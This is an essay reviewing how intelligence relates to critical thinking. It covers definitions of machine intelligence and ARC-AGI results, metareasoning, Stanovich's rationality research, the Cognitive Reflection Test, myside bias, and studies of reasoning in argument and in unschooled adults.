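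Block is right that behaviour alone doesn't logically guarantee thought, but physical limits on memory matter more to the question of what a capable system needs. A system with limited memory can't store the giant table, so it has to work out most of its answers when it needs them, using rules that cover many cases. Using such rules doesn't necessarily require reflection. A pocket calculator can multiply any two ten-digit numbers, of which there are about 10<sup>20</sup> pairs, without storing the products or examining its own reasoning.

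### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter deliberately left limited resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just for having a smaller brain. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, did base his definition on efficiency, though he meant efficiency in learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that high skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce any amount of it with built-in knowledge or training data. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise to those tasks.

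*Priors* are the knowledge a system starts with, and *experience* is the practice it gets. *Generalization difficulty* measures how far the test differs from the practice. Suppose the shortest program that passes the test is 1,000 bits long, and producing it from the shortest program that performs perfectly on the practice tasks takes 200 more bits. The difficulty is then 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the practice program already passes the test, the difficulty is zero. If two systems have the same priors and the same practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

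Under Chollet's definition, Block's machine has skill but shows no intelligence, because it has every answer before the conversation begins and learns nothing from it. The definition excludes the machine without mentioning thought or reason.

Chollet's definition also includes error correction, but the feedback comes from outside the system. In his formal model, the system produces a program for the task, the task scores the program's answer and returns feedback, and the system updates itself. A system that never learned from its mistakes would score poorly, but it does not have to find those mistakes itself. Where feedback is scarce, a system that can reject its own bad guesses will need less practice, so the definition indirectly favours self-checking. Chollet also treats goals as fixed. He assumes that the system aims for high skill, but he does not model why.

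Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale. He considers human intelligence broad but specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, for example, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. He thinks tests of general intelligence should use human abilities as their reference.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only the basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that he believes people are born with. They were hard for AI for years, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25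 per cent in December 2026.

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose unstated rules and goals a player must discover by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen, and a system beats the test when it needs no more actions than people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in September at a cost of $26,000. The same model reached 99.9 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100 per cent with an adapted setup.

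Much of the difference between setups seems to come from memory, since a player that forgets which guesses have failed is likely to repeat them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could keep its previous reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official setup.

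These games reward part of critical thinking, since a player has to drop a wrong idea about the rules when it fails in play. They test premise-checking poorly, because nobody gives the player a false premise to accept or reject. A high score may also reflect skill at one class of puzzle more than general intelligence, a risk that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. Percentage scores can hide large differences in efficiency, which Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on all three versions, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

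### When thinking is worth its cost

Chollet's definition deals mainly with how much practice a system needs to learn a skill. Thinking also takes time, and in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had already worked out how an agent could take that into account. Metareasoning means reasoning about one's own reasoning, for instance about whether to think for longer. Russell and Wefald treated a computation as an action whose value is the improvement it can be expected to make to the agent's final choice, minus what the agent loses by taking the time to do it.

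Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent that doesn't think any further should take A and get 10. If it first finds out what B is worth, it will take B when B is worth 16 and A when B is worth 0, for an average result of (16 + 10)/2 = 13. Thinking raises the expected result by 3, so it is worth doing only if it uses resources worth less than 3.

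*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, describes two ways a computation can be pointless. It may take more time or other resources than its result is worth, or it may be unable to change the agent's choice. If B were worth either 0 or 9, the agent would choose A whatever it found out, because A is worth more, so even a quick check would be a waste.

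An unreliable check can be worthless for the same reason. Suppose the agent's estimate of B is right only 75 per cent of the time. The agent takes B when the estimate is 16, because B is then worth 12 on average, and takes A when the estimate is 0. The average result is 11, so thinking is now worth at most 1. If the estimate is right less than 62.5 per cent of the time, B is worth less than 10 on average even after a favourable estimate, and the agent should ignore the check. So more reflection is not always better, even for an agent with plenty of time.

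The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs, which is a weakness when the agent needs to check its premises. Suppose acting on a faulty gauge reading would cost an engineer 100 and a perfect check costs 2. An engineer who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance the gauge is wrong expects the check to save 5, so she makes it. One who puts the chance at 1 per cent expects to save only 1 and doesn't. One who has never considered that gauges can be wrong sees no value in checking. All three act rationally given their beliefs, so an agent can do the calculation perfectly and still be gullible.

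The engineer could stop to ask whether 1 per cent is a sensible estimate, but that takes time too. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) pointed out that resources spent planning how to solve a problem are no longer available for solving it. An agent that tried to justify every decision about how long to think would never start solving the problem. At some point it has to rely on a habit, such as checking readings whenever a mistake would be expensive. The agent can acquire the habit through evolution, schooling or training, and can follow it without reflecting on it.

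Psychologists have applied the same reasoning to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose to understand human thinking as the best use of limited computing resources. A researcher describes the problem people face and the mental operations available to them, works out which strategy would best balance accuracy and effort, and then compares that strategy's predictions with what people do. In the example above, someone who takes option A without investigating will miss the 16 half the time. That is still the right decision if investigating would have reduced the payoff by 4, though an observer might call it careless.

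Lieder and Griffiths say that models of this kind can reconcile the mind's most impressive abilities with people's apparent irrationality. This makes a person's failure to question a claim weaker evidence that they reason badly. But the approach can excuse almost any mistake if a researcher may assume that avoiding it would have taken too much time or mental effort, so the explanation is convincing only when there is independent evidence of how much was needed. Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's mental shortcuts to be perfectly rational in this sense.

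### Why long tasks reward catching errors

The value of checking rises steeply with the length of a task. Suppose a task has 500 steps, an agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent. If checking catches and repairs nine in ten errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of success rises to 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61 per cent. The chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps without checking and after 693 steps with it.

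The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that repairs take no effort and that the checker never spoils a correct step. Real checkers sometimes raise false alarms, and if this one also ruined one correct step in a thousand, the chance of success would fall from 61 to about 37 per cent. Errors are often not independent. A solver who misunderstands a sign convention may make the same mistake at steps 3 and 40, then miss both when checking the work. A checker with different weaknesses would be more likely to catch them. Repairs usually take some effort, but 500 steps contain only five errors on average, so even fairly laborious repairs could be worthwhile.

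As with the search for a 20-step solution, the result is the same whichever part of a system catches the errors. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that divides the work. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several copies of a language model separately write and test programs, and a refiner component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tests ideas about the rules in short bursts of actions and records in a file which ones it has ruled out. The system scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two public leaderboards. The arithmetic is the same whether the system is described as checking itself or as having parts that check each other.

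By this arithmetic, an agent needs some process that removes errors if its steps are fallible and its task is long enough that a single error can ruin it. Whether it also needs to check premises depends on the problems it receives, because catching wrong steps doesn't help when the starting point is false. If one task in five rests on a false premise that nobody notices, the chance of success falls from 61 to 49 per cent, and even perfect checking of the steps could not raise it above 80. Premise-checking is then well worth the effort, but an agent that receives only sound problems can do without it. Questioning the goal doesn't raise any of these scores, because Legg and Hutter's rewards, Chollet's task scores and the values of options A and B are all fixed before the agent starts to think.

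## Tests of whether intelligent people think critically, from 1998

Psychologists can test intelligence and critical thinking in the same people and see whether those who do well on one also do well on the other, but for a long time few did. Research on heuristics and biases, the mental shortcuts people take and the mistakes that result, began with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the early 1970s and dealt mainly with mistakes that nearly everyone makes. In 1998, Keith Stanovich and Richard West published experiments on who avoids these mistakes and whether those people have high test scores.

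Most of this research is about "rationality". *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) defines it as holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs. The part about beliefs is close to critical thinking, but the part about action is closer to instrumental intelligence because it takes the goals as given. These tests therefore reveal almost nothing about whether intelligent people question their goals.

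### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

In one classic task, four cards on a table show A, K, 8 and 5. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to work out which cards one must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people correctly choose A, but about half of them choose A and 8. Nothing behind the 8 could break the rule, because the rule doesn't restrict what goes with an even number. The other card to turn over is the 5, because a vowel behind it would break the rule. *Rational and Irrational Thought*, Stanovich's 2009 article in Scientific American, reports that 90 per cent of people answer wrongly. People tend to look for a card that would confirm the rule, when they should look for one that could refute it, as Popper recommended.

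Another task concerns a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. The task is to estimate how likely a randomly chosen person who tests positive is to have the disease. The correct answer is about 2 per cent, but the most common answer is 95 per cent. Among 1,000 people, there will be about one true case and about 50 false positives, so roughly one in 51 people who test positive has the disease.

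Other tasks test whether people can judge an argument independently of its conclusion. One example is the argument that all living things need water and roses need water, so roses are living things. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because the premises allow for lifeless things that need water.

In their 1998 experiments, Stanovich and West compared performance on such tasks with scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam that correlates strongly with intelligence tests. The correlations ranged from 0.17 for outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, to 0.47 for arguments like the one about roses. When they added together the scores from several tasks, the correlation rose above 0.5.

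Some of the official answers can be disputed. In one kind of problem, a sample contains 996 women and 4 men, and a randomly chosen member is described in a way that fits the stereotype of a man. The official answer is that this person is probably a woman. But if the description is 249 times as likely to fit a man as a woman, the two answers are equally good, because the sample has 249 times as many women as men. Someone who thinks carefully about how strong the description is as evidence could therefore lose a point. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, concede that reasonable people could disagree about some of these items.

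### The bat and the ball

Frederick (2005) introduced the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. In the most famous question, someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball together. The bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball, and the test-taker must work out the price of the ball.

The ball costs 5 cents. If it costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* is 0.05. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The other two questions also have a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes, not 100 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covers half the lake on day 47, not day 24.

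Frederick had good evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first. On paper, people often crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 cents, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92 per cent of people would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent.

He compared the problem with one that has no tempting wrong answer. A banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The answer is that the bagel costs 12 cents. People get this problem right far more often, though the calculation is if anything harder. They evidently have the skill to solve the bat-and-ball problem but don't use it, because an answer has already come to mind. This resembles Dewey's point that nothing prompts reflection while activity runs smoothly.

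Over 26 months, 3,428 people took the test, most of them students. They averaged 1.24 correct answers out of 3. A third got none right, and 17 per cent got all three. Students at more selective universities generally did better, with averages of 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 0.57 at the University of Toledo. Yet slightly more than half of the MIT students missed at least one question. Scores on the test had a correlation of 0.44 with SAT scores and 0.43 with scores on the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test that employers use.

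### Stanovich's three minds

Stanovich coined the term "dysrationalia", modelled on "dyslexia", for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. His explanation builds on a common distinction, defended in Evans and Stanovich (2013), between two types of thinking. Type 1 processes, such as recognising a face, run automatically. Type 2 processes need working memory, the limited store that holds information while people use it. Stanovich splits Type 2 thinking into two parts, so his model has three "minds".

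- The *autonomous mind* produces quick answers without effort, such as 10 cents.
- The *algorithmic mind* supplies computing power. It can suppress the quick answer and hold an alternative in working memory for long enough to work it out.
- The *reflective mind* contains a person's goals, beliefs and thinking dispositions. It determines whether the person stops to check the quick answer at all.

Under this model, a person can fail the bat-and-ball problem by never doubting their first answer, by doubting it but being unable to keep track of the calculation, or by lacking the necessary knowledge, which here is simple algebra. Stanovich calls such knowledge "mindware", a term he took from the psychologist David Perkins. He argues that intelligence tests mostly measure the algorithmic mind, because test-takers are told to do their best on problems that obviously need thought.

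People's best performance may be a poor guide to their usual performance. In 1988, Paul Sackett and colleagues compared supermarket cashiers' maximum speed at processing items with their normal speed and found very low correlations between the two.

In a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. More than 80 per cent of people say it cannot be determined, because Anne may or may not be married. Most people can reason through both possibilities if they know they have to, for instance because "cannot be determined" is not among the options. According to Stanovich, intelligent people are only slightly more likely to do so unprompted.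 The puzzle also shows a risk of premise-checking, because declaring a question unanswerable can be a way to avoid thinking about it.

The model fits these results well, but direct evidence for a separate reflective mind is weaker. If dispositions explain why equally intelligent people differ in rationality, measuring dispositions should improve predictions of rationality considerably. In research that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, a questionnaire measure of dispositions accounted for only 3 per cent of the differences in rational thinking after the researchers controlled for SAT scores. This low figure may partly reflect the limits of questionnaires, since people who rarely question their own opinions may sincerely describe themselves as open-minded.

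### How strong the link is

Stanovich and West report correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and many tasks that test probabilistic and scientific reasoning. They conclude that there is plenty of room for intelligent people to be irrational.

These correlations are low partly because the tests are crude. A task with only a handful of questions gives a noisy score, and noise in either of two scores reduces the correlation between them. Suppose two abilities truly correlate at 0.54, but the test of one has a reliability of 0.46 and the test of the other 0.81, where 1 would mean no random error. The expected correlation between the scores is 0.54 × √(0.46 × 0.81), or about 0.33. University students are also more alike in intelligence than people in general, which lowers the correlation further. Stanovich and West reply that substantial discrepancies remain even after correcting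 for both problems.

Burgoyne and colleagues dealt with the noise by estimating latent variables, which represent what several tests have in common and so leave out most of the random error in each. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and elsewhere in Atlanta. They used four tasks to measure rationality and ten to measure intelligence, including pattern puzzles and tests of memory for letters and the ability to ignore distractions. The latent variables for general intelligence and rationality had a correlation of 0.54.

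Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one quantity that goes with differences in the other, which here is 29 per cent. If both abilities follow a normal distribution, one can also calculate how often a person who is above the median on one is above the median on the other. For a correlation *r*, the probability is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

With a correlation of *r* = 0.54, a person of above-average intelligence has a 68 per cent chance of also being above average in rationality (0.5 + arcsin(0.54)/π ≈ 0.68). The chance would be 50 per cent if intelligence and rationality were unrelated. Among a hundred people of above-average intelligence, about 32 would be below average in rationality.

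| Correlation | Where it comes from | Shared variance | Chance of being above the median on one, given the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relation | 0% | 50% |
| 0.20 | Single reasoning tasks, low end | 4% | 56% |
| 0.35 | Single reasoning tasks, high end | 12% | 61% |
| 0.54 | Latent variables, 331 people | 29% | 68% |
| 0.695 | Stanovich's 20-part rationality test | 48% | 74% |

The figure of 0.54 depends on a narrow idea of rationality. Burgoyne and colleagues left out one of the four tasks, a set of diagnostic problems like the one about the rare disease, because people who did better on everything else did worse on it. They suspect that confusing wording caused this. The card task contributed little, since people solved fewer than one problem in ten on average. The figure therefore mostly reflects the ability to judge simple probabilities, especially to see that a woman is more likely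 to be a bank teller than to be a bank teller who is also an active feminist.

Stanovich's own fuller test suggests a closer link between intelligence and rational thinking. He, West and Maggie Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking in 2016, and Burgoyne and colleagues report that its scores correlated at 0.695 with scores on a short test of vocabulary and analogies. At that correlation, about a quarter of the people who score above the median on one test would still score below it on the other.

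Some researchers think it is a mistake to distinguish rationality from intelligence. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes findings by the psychologist Timothy Bates that irrationality might be another measure of low intelligence. Twin studies like this one compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. If one twin's intelligence predicts the other's rationality better among identical twins than among fraternal twins, the same genes probably influence both traits. But two traits can have the same genetic roots without being the same trait. For example, people with long arms tend to have long legs, for much the same genetic reasons, but arm length doesn't exactly predict leg length.

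The higher correlations are better estimates of the overall link than 0.20 to 0.35, because they come from longer or less noisy measurements. But they average over many skills, so they could be high even if one of those skills doesn't depend on intelligence at all.

### Reflection or arithmetic?

In 2011 Toplak, West and Stanovich reported that Frederick's three-question Cognitive Reflection Test measures something that intelligence tests miss. They gave it to 346 people, mostly undergraduates, along with 15 problems on heuristics and biases and 5 on logical arguments. The intelligence tests, which were vocabulary and pattern puzzles, explained 17.3 per cent of the differences in rational thinking. Tests of memory and mental control added 5.6 per cent, and questionnaires on dispositions added 2.1. The Cognitive Reflection Test then added 11.2 per cent to the 25 per cent that the other measures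 had explained. When the researchers added the intelligence tests last instead, those contributed only 4.2 per cent.

One objection is that all three questions are maths problems, as are several of the problems on which they predict performance. Toplak and her colleagues did not control for skill with numbers. Frederick had accepted that mathematical skill and reading comprehension help people answer the questions.

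Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, tried to separate reflection from arithmetic by looking at errors on the bat-and-ball problem. Someone who answers 10 cents has gone with the first thought, but someone who answers 20 cents has presumably rejected it and then miscalculated. They counted the first error as a failure of reflection and the second as a failure of arithmetic, and found that only arithmetic predicted good decisions. A weakness of this method is that the problem produces few errors of the second kind, since Frederick reports that nearly everyone who avoids 10 cents gives the right answer. It therefore offers few cases in which reflection can be distinguished from arithmetic.

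In *The false allure of fast lures*, Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020) compared the test with ordinary maths problems that have no tempting wrong answer, and found that the two measured practically the same thing. In a 2022 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Otero, Salgado and Moscoso similarly found that general intelligence and numerical ability accounted for most of the differences in reflection scores.

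The critics then joined Frederick and Kahneman in an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) compared eight questions that have tempting wrong answers with eight maths questions of similar difficulty that don't. The questions with tempting answers better predicted a wide range of beliefs, preferences and judgments, and Meyer and colleagues traced all of this advantage to reflection. They also showed that a test can measure reflection without any maths. This is the best evidence on the dispute so far, partly because Attali and Bar-Hillel signed a conclusion that went against their earlier one. The original three-question test still isn't a pure measure of reflection, because the advantage is what remains after allowing for mathematical ability, which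 explains much of the score.

Repeating the test makes little difference to scores. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, examined 14,053 online workers who had taken it up to 25 times. Each repetition raised the score by 0.024 questions on average. At that rate, it would take about 40 repetitions to gain one correct answer. The entire improvement came from a minority who kept spending time on the questions. The others seldom reconsidered their answers, as one would expect if the test measures a disposition as well as a skill.

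### Better reflection or better intuitions?

Even if intelligent people give more correct answers, they may not be reflecting more. Someone who has done enough algebra may see at once that the answer is 5 cents and have nothing to correct. Burgoyne and colleagues cite 2018 work by Valerie Thompson and others, in which people who scored higher on an intelligence test were more likely to be right in their first, quick answer.

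In *The smart intuitor* (2020), Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys tested whether intelligent people reason better because they correct wrong intuitions or because their intuitions are right to begin with. People answered each problem twice. The first time, they had only a few seconds and also had to remember a pattern, which left them little capacity for deliberate thought. The second time, they could think for as long as they liked. Cognitive ability correlated at 0.42 with being right both times, but only at 0.13 with correcting a wrong first answer.

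On these problems, intelligence seems to help mainly by reducing the need for reflection. This resembles the Dreyfus brothers' account of expert chess, in which years of practice replace deliberation at the board. It may also have the same limit, since good intuitions about familiar types of puzzle don't necessarily extend to unfamiliar ones. Some of these people may have developed their intuitions by reflecting on similar problems at school until the right answer became automatic.

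Psychologists can also ask people to think aloud. *Tell Us What You Really Think*, a 2023 study, used this method with verbal puzzles, such as which place you are in after passing the runner in second place. The tempting answer is first, but the right answer is second. Most of the correct answers involved reflection and most of the tempting wrong answers did not, but there were exceptions in both cases. A high score is therefore decent evidence of reflection in a group, but weaker evidence about any one person.

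### Judging one's own side

Intelligence helps least with myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in a way that favours what one already believes. Stanovich and West told one group of Americans that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other cars, and 78.4 per cent wanted to ban its sale in the United States. A second group read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, had the same record and that Germany was considering a ban. In that group, 51.4 per cent thought Germany should ban it. More intelligent participants showed the same bias as the rest.

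Perkins had found something similar in the 1980s by asking people to list arguments on an issue. More intelligent people listed more arguments, but the extra ones mostly supported their own position.

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. These included myside bias, the sunk-cost effect (reluctance to abandon something one has already paid for) and framing effects (choosing differently when the same options are worded differently). Some other biases did correlate with cognitive ability, including those tested by the card task and by arguments with believable conclusions.

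The instructions seem to make much of the difference. In the argument about roses, the experimenter tells people to ignore what they believe and judge only whether the conclusion follows, and intelligent people are better at doing this. In the car experiment, nobody tells participants to ignore their nationality, and each participant sees only one version, so they have no comparison to alert them. So intelligence correlates with the ability to set beliefs aside, but hardly at all with the tendency to do so unprompted. Similarly, the language model o4-mini found most planted contradictions only when the prompt told it to check.

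"Independent of intelligence" may be too strong. Nearly all the participants were university students, and an experiment that shows each person only one version can compare groups but can't measure an individual's bias. Even comparing groups precisely takes a large sample. Favouring one's own view is also not always a mistake. A doctor who has read fifty good trials of a drug is right to be more suspicious of a new trial that contradicts them. But this defence is weak for the car experiment, because both groups read the same safety figures.

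Intelligence might even make the bias worse, because a clever person can find better excuses. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, first released in 2013. Participants read a small table of results like one in Stanovich's article, in which 200 treated patients improved and 75 did not, while 50 untreated patients improved and 15 did not. The improvement rate was 73 per cent with the treatment and 77 per cent without it, but many people see the 200 and conclude that the treatment works.

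Kahan's team gave 1,111 Americans a table of this kind. Some saw results for a skin cream, and others saw results on how a ban on carrying concealed handguns affected crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream table, but on the gun ban their politics mattered more. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun-ban table correctly if the result suited their politics, and highly numerate people were 45 points more likely. Kahan's explanation was that people look harder at a result they dislike, and that this helps most if they can do the calculation.

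The finding became famous but has not held up well. Replications gave mixed results, and in 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand published one titled *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. It now seems unlikely that ability generally strengthens political bias. This is compatible with Stanovich and West's result, because ability did not reduce the bias in their studies.

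### Critical thinking outside the laboratory

If critical thinking is more than a by-product of intelligence, it should help predict how people's lives go even among people of equal intelligence. Heather Butler and colleagues tested this in 2017 by giving 244 students and other adults an intelligence test, a critical thinking test by the psychologist Diane Halpern, and a list of bad experiences that better decisions might have prevented. People who scored higher on either test reported fewer of these experiences. Critical thinking scores predicted the experiences better than intelligence scores did, and adding them to intelligence scores improved the prediction.

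Burgoyne and colleagues cite a similar result from 2007, when Wändi Bruine de Bruin and her colleagues found that people who did poorly on tests of decision-making reported more bad outcomes, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new kinds of problems). Both studies rely on self-reports, and neither can rule out that money or family background affected both test scores and misfortunes. Careful thinkers might also remember their mistakes better, which would make the true link stronger than the reported one.

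Frederick's data suggest how reflection might help. Of the people who got none of his questions right, 35 per cent said they would rather have $3,800 next month than $3,400 this month, compared with 60 per cent of those who got all three right. Taking the smaller sum is like paying 280 per cent annual interest, which a moment's thought shows to be a bad deal. The groups hardly differed when thinking gave them no such clear reason to choose, as when they were asked whether they would rather have a tooth pulled today or in two weeks. The choices were hypothetical, however.

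In children, critical thinking and schoolwork appear to support each other. Lv, Zhou and Ren (2025), in *The bidirectional relationship between critical thinking and academic achievement*, followed elementary school pupils for three years. Pupils who thought more critically went on to know more about their school subjects, and those who knew more went on to think more critically. General cognitive ability did not account for either link. The researchers only observed the children, so they cannot prove that one caused the other, according to PsyPost's *Critical thinking and academic achievement reinforce each other over time, study finds*.

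In their 2021 review, Halpern and Dunn accept that a high IQ is associated with academic success and less crime, but they argue that critical thinking is the better model of intelligence for real-world problems. The studies of life outcomes give this argument some support. They don't show that critical thinking generally matters more than intelligence, because a test made of everyday situations is better suited to predicting everyday mistakes. An intelligence test would probably better predict, say, how quickly someone learns calculus.

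## Where human reflection comes from: argument, schooling and apes, 2011 to 2025

Tests on adults can't show where reflection comes from, because nearly everyone who takes them has grown up with language, other people's objections and school. Reflection might emerge once a brain is large enough, which would fit the fact that human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. Humans might also have evolved reasoning to argue with each other, or they might learn to reflect from parents, teachers and books. Each account could explain the difference between people and apes. To compare them, researchers have studied people judging each other's arguments, adults who never went to school, and apes.

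### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others produce. On their account, people gain a great deal from what others tell them, but a speaker who says that a river is safe to cross may be lying or mistaken. Listeners can protect themselves by trusting some speakers more than others and by checking new claims against what they already believe, but they will then reject some true claims that surprise them. A speaker can overcome this by starting from premises the listener accepts and showing that it would be inconsistent to deny the conclusion.

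Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" in a narrow sense. Most of the mind's conclusions come from intuitive inference, which gives people a belief without making them aware of any reasons for it. In reasoning, a person is also aware of the reasons, which makes it close to reflection. Even so, they think people judge by intuition whether a reason is good. Most people find "I think, therefore I am" convincing at once, although philosophers still dispute why it is a good argument. Someone can examine a belief, then the reason for it, then the reason for that, but must eventually rely on a sense that one thing follows from another.

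If reasoning evolved to correct the reasoner's own beliefs, we would expect people to look for objections to those beliefs. If it evolved for persuasion, we would expect them to look mostly for support, and to demand good arguments only when someone else is trying to persuade them. Perkins found that intelligent people mainly list extra arguments for their own side, which fits the second prediction.

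In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) had people judge their own arguments, presented as a stranger's. Online, 237 Americans answered five short logic problems and explained their answers. In one problem, a shop sells apples among other things, none of the apples are organic, and participants had to say what is certain about the shop's fruit. The valid answer is that some of it is not organic. Participants then saw each problem again, with their earlier answer and an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the researchers secretly presented each participant's real answer and argument as the other person's, and a different answer as the participant's own.

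Afterwards, 53 per cent said they had noticed the switch. Of the rest, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 per cent of the arguments for invalid answers but 41 per cent of those for valid ones. The share with the right answer rose from 41 to 62 per cent. Some people probably stood by the answer they thought was theirs, but that alone would not make them reject bad arguments more often than good ones. In a second experiment, with 174 people, the rejection rate was 58 per cent.

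These people criticized a supposed stranger's reasoning better than their own, but still not especially well. Four in ten of those who had reasoned correctly gave up a sound argument for a wrong answer they had never chosen. People who had solved the problem were also more likely to notice the switch, so the results come disproportionately from weaker reasoners.

Discussion can make use of this asymmetry. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students the card task, which involves finding the cards that could break a rule. About one in ten students solved it alone, but about three-quarters of small groups did. Someone who sees why the 5 card matters can explain it, and the others can recognise that the explanation is right. Mercier and Sperber (2019) also describe an experiment in which people seemed to rate equally strong arguments the same whether they came from a trusted or a distrusted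 source. But if everyone in a group shares a false premise, there may be nobody to object to it.

The main criticism came from the psychologist Jonathan Evans. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), he accepts that reasoning may have evolved primarily for argument, but says that it later came to support reflective thinking and important decisions. Mercier and Sperber don't deny that reasoning has other uses. They compare it to the human foot, which is better adapted to walking but can also be used for running. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how well people reason alone. The experiments can't settle what reasoning evolved for, because people might also be lenient with their own arguments simply to save effort.

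### White bears and rice farmers

If people evolved to reason, adults who never went to school should be able to do it. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria tested such adults in Central Asia in 1931 and 1932, when the government was collectivising farms and opening schools there. He told villagers that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. Then he asked what colour the bears are in Novaya Zemlya. Villagers with even a year or two of schooling usually said white, but many who could not read declined to answer. One man said he had seen only a black bear, and that each place has its own animals. He added that he might believe an old man who had seen a white bear.

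Luria described these interviews in *Cognitive Development* (1976) and concluded that people without schooling reason from practical experience and find it hard to draw conclusions from words alone. But the man's refusal doesn't show that he couldn't reason. He was in effect arguing that one needs an eyewitness to know about distant animals, and that he hadn't heard from one. When Luria told him that cotton needs heat and dryness and asked whether it grows in cold, damp England, he first said he didn't know. He then made a good conditional inference, that it would not grow there if the land was damp and poor.

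The man also asked what the claim was based on, which Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to do with the gauge reading. This doesn't make him good at detecting false premises, though. He would presumably have given the same answer if Luria's claims had been false, and a person who declines every question about unseen places avoids the ones with false premises without having to detect them.

His refusal mainly shows that he didn't follow an unusual rule of conversation, which is to treat a stranger's statement as true for the sake of the question and ignore everything else. Schools teach this rule all the time. For example, a pupil doing a maths exercise isn't supposed to ask whether the train really left at noon. The rule helps critical thinking because testing a hypothesis means supposing it is true and working out what would follow. But the rule may also teach people to accept whatever figures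 a question contains.

Sylvia Scribner, an American psychologist, found the same kind of refusal in Liberia in the 1970s. She told Kpelle villagers that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith is a Kpelle man. One man replied that he could answer if he knew Mr Smith, but he did not know him. Scribner noticed that this reply was itself hypothetical reasoning. When villagers justified their answers by referring to the premises, they were nearly always right.

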